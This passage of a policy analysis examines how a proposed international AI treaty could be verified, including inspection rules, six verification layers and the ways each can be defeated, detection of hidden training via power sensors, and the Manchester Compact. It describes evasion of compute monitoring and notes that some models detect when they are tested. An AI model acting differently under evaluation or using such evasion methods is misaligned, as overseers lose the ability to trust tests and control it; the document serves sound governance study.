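Suppose American intelligence finds signs of an undeclared data centre with 1,000 chips in western China. Under the draft, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection, but the council must approve it unanimously, so China could refuse. If China agreed, it would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could search vehicles leaving the site, which would make it hard to remove the chips, but staff could still wipe the records of how the chips had been used.

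A refusal would itself be informative. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation. But the council could not formally find China in breach without China's vote either, so the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence and pressure, as it does now. The draft would still help in less hostile disputes, because a member must answer a complaint within five days and many suspicions have innocent explanations.

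This weakness would be fairly easy to fix. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, and the MIRI text could include the same rule, though the United States and China would then be less likely to sign the treaty.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for agreements on AI. Each layer could in principle check compliance on its own, so a country trying to cheat would have to defeat all six at once.

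| Layer | How the check works | Maturity | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their work for inspectors to test | Limited versions on sale, with many known flaws | A security flaw, or a weakness the manufacturer hid |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined sample the data passing between chips | Mostly designs | Traffic that avoids the taps or that inspectors cannot decrypt |
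| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use and similar signals with declared work, and re-run samples | Small laboratory tests | Disguised work, or amounts within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations to inspectors | Ready to use | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Ready to use | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for secret projects | In use | Good counter-intelligence |

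Security features in the chips would reveal the most. They could also let a tester examine a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic. But in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and a government has far greater resources. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

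Network taps avoid that problem because engineers can add them to existing data centres. But capturing all the traffic would require taps between individual chips, where manufacturers would need to redesign the equipment. A tap between servers is easier to install but misses the traffic inside each server. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a traffic-capturing device that both sides could trust, but so far it is only a schematic design.

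The most encouraging test so far used a physical sensor. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current while the chip was idle or processing user requests, then had software flag anything different. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

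That is impressive for a sensor with no access to the chip's software, but the test used one chip and a very small model, and the operator did not adapt its tricks to the detector. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. When Kimpson slipped about 90 seconds of training into the initial half-hour reference recording, the detector completely missed one kind of disguised training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise that recording as carefully as the monitoring itself.

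Earlier tests instead used software trained on examples of forbidden work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used the chips' built-in readings, so an inspector would have to trust that the readings were genuine. Kimpson reports that the software's accuracy reached 98% across nine types of chip but that detection fell to 43% against one form of disguise that was not in its training examples.

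Governments could start using the three layers that rely on people much sooner. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. Whistleblowers would take a great risk, so the MIRI draft provides asylum for them and their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewarding informants as one American financial regulator does. The regulator gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government might see such payments as bribing its citizens to betray it. Projects will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work, which leaves fewer potential informants.

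National intelligence agencies are the most likely to find an undeclared project. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies. Countries without strong intelligence agencies would have to rely on what the United States or China told them.

Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the methods need years of development, but they are somewhat more hopeful about an agreement that governments need soon, provided that governments let inspectors in. They add that inspectors who test a model must make sure it is the one the country actually uses.

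Another problem is that Baker and colleagues designed the six layers to oversee thousands of chips working for months, while the MIRI draft regulates clusters of as few as 17. Even if all six layers worked as intended, they would verify the ban on very large runs much better than the limits at 10^22 and 10^24 operations.

### Comparison with nuclear and chemical weapons

Supporters of a treaty often cite arms control as a precedent. How well the precedent applies depends on how easily inspectors can see the forbidden activity, how much lawful activity resembles it, and how quickly a violator could complete it.

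| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Large AI training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Large plants and radioactive material | A weapons plant can look like an ordinary chemical works | Large data centres are visible by satellite, but their work is not |
| Similar lawful activity | Civil nuclear power | Much of the chemical industry | Running existing models on the same chips |
| Time a cheat needs | Weeks to years, depending on the plants it already has | Possibly weeks with a suitable plant | About a month for 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s |

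The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. These work well because a bomb-maker has to move or process nuclear material, and a broken seal shows that someone has done so. But a chip can switch from answering questions to forbidden training without being moved. Cameras would show that the chips were still there, but inspectors would need the sensors, taps or re-runs to know what the chips were being used for.

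In this respect AI is closer to chemical weapons, which a country can make with ordinary industrial equipment. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities and opened them to inspectors. They can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but Scher notes that none has ever done so. The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating, or governments may fear the consequences of accusing another member, so the convention gives little evidence of how such inspections would work between hostile powers.

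Timing is a bigger problem for a ban on AI than for one on nuclear weapons. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal, but a government that expelled the inspectors could use 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed to complete 10^26 operations in 29 days. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected the idea because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

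A more useful precedent may be the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. A first AI treaty could similarly cover only the largest data centres and extend to smaller ones as verification improved.

### Hidden chips and military sites

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for any such agreement. The MIRI group estimates that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China by 2025. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about a month.

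Supporters reply that a secret site also needs builders, electricity, cooling equipment and staff, each of which can reveal it. A country is therefore unlikely to be able to hide a cluster as large as those companies use for their leading models. These signs are much less likely to expose a site with only 1,000 chips. The risk from such a site depends on how dangerous a model trained on so few chips could be, and that danger grows as algorithms improve.

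Military data centres are an obvious place to hide a forbidden project, and governments are least willing to open them to inspectors. The MIRI draft covers them but allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors stayed outside each other's former missile factories and checked the lorries that left, sometimes with X-rays. Scher and colleagues doubt that watching a data centre from outside would be enough. A treaty that exempted the armed forces would be easier to sign, but each side would still fear that the other was secretly running a forbidden project.

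### Research that needs few chips

A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. In a 2025 study cited by Scher, Peter Barnett examined the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 and found that developers had made around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. A researcher could do such work in a spare room without reaching any chip limit in the MIRI draft.

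Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or make violations less likely. For example, researchers in sensitive fields could register their plans in advance or work alongside resident auditors like those at American nuclear power plants. AI systems could search a company's code for forbidden methods and report only those, which would protect the company's other secrets.

The problem is probably smaller than Barnett's figure suggests, for two reasons. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret team would eventually need a large cluster to test its ideas. If that cluster were monitored, inspectors could notice an undeclared training method. Second, there are few relevant researchers, probably thousands or tens of thousands, and most would obey the law. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into such research to between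 1% and 10% of its former level.

Both arguments get weaker as AI does more of the research. A government could run thousands of copies of a capable model on hidden chips instead of recruiting human researchers, who may have family abroad. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask existing models to do on nearly every suitable cluster in the world, which would be far more intrusive than looking only for large training runs. Scher remains unsure how well countries could verify research restrictions.

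### The power of the monitoring body

The MIRI draft would let officials read training data, track where researchers work and decide which ideas scientists may publish. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the training limits immediately and keep them lowered for up to 30 days without the council's approval. Two governments could change the rules, which would apply to most of the world's countries.

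Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever controls a superintelligence, possibly a handful of people at one company, could gain unrivalled power. This is a strong reply for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away or impossible would see a large surveillance system with little benefit.

Baker and colleagues suggest three limits that would help in either case. Monitoring could cover only very large clusters, inspectors could receive a pass-or-fail result instead of the underlying data, and any order to disable chips could require approval from several parties. Monitoring only very large clusters would protect ordinary researchers best, but it would leave out the small clusters that the MIRI group wants to control.

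### Whether a pause favours the less scrupulous

Critics of a pause fear that careful countries would stop while others carried on. The MIRI group agrees that a one-sided halt would achieve little. It estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries did. This is why the draft includes export controls and the threat of force.

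A threat to bomb a country's data centres if it breaks the ban is believable against a small country with one large data centre. It is much less believable between the United States and China, since neither could carry it out without risking nuclear war. Those two would instead have to believe that cheating is pointless, because a superintelligence nobody can control would threaten its maker too. A government that trusted its own scientists to control a superintelligence would not be deterred.

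Verification can still make cheating less attractive. If inspectors would probably discover a secret project early, a country that cheated would lose most of its head start, because its rival would resume work too. Verification only has to detect large violations before they produce a decisive advantage.

### Permitted but audited development

Governments could instead let developers continue under agreed safety rules and check that developers comply. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring companies to test their most advanced models for the ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction. If the results were bad, the developer would have to reduce the risk and pass further tests before releasing the model widely. Countries could also agree to disclose their largest models or share access to them.

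Countries would give up less under such an agreement, so they would have less reason to cheat or stay out. It would also preserve the benefits of better AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed writing testing, auditing and independent evaluators into national law, along with measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

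However, audits require more access to secrets than verifying a ban does. Under a ban, an inspector who finds any very large training run has found a violation. If such runs are legal, the inspector must find out which model the run produced, whether the developer tested that model or a weaker one, and whether the safeguards are still in place after release. The tests are also unreliable, since some models can detect when they are being tested. And a dangerous model would exist before anyone examined it, so spies could steal it.

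The choice depends mainly on how much warning one expects. If dangerous abilities appear gradually and tests detect them, audits could be enough. If they could appear suddenly during training, only a limit set beforehand would help. Both approaches share many first steps, because both need a register of large clusters and a secure place for the two sides to examine a model.

### The Manchester Compact and national positions

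The UK is proposing an agreement closer to audits than to a ban. It will lead the G20 in 2027, and Andy Burnham wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November that year. 10 Downing Street says the compact would rest on four principles: people stay in control of AI and can intervene when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. The published outline doesn't limit training or chips, or provide for countries to inspect each other.

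Burnham's argument for urgency rests on a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute plans to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These could be more useful than the compact's general principles, because inspectors need precise rules to check.

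The G20 adopted AI principles in 2019, but they are not binding, and the group has no record of enforcing agreements on AI. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race between countries. Governments can easily use cooperative language without committing to anything, so the documents are weak evidence that the same countries would accept inspectors.

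The United States is the main obstacle. President Trump, who rejects guardrails on AI, has made winning the AI race against China a top national priority, the Associated Press reports. His administration will still work with allies on narrower problems. Burnham has announced a partnership with the United States to use AI to protect critical infrastructure from attack, according to diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*.

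China presented AI as a matter for international cooperation when it led the G20 in 2016. It recently proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, which shows that it is willing to restrict the spread of some dangerous systems. Neither position commits China to limiting its own training runs or admitting foreign inspectors.

The EU already has a form of audited AI development under its AI Act. It could offer the act's rules on reporting and access to models as a template for the compact, but those rules bind companies that sell in Europe and do not cover a foreign government's secret project.

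An agreement at the Manchester summit would come almost a year from now. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait that long to act, and he wants the international work to begin as soon as Britain takes over the G20.
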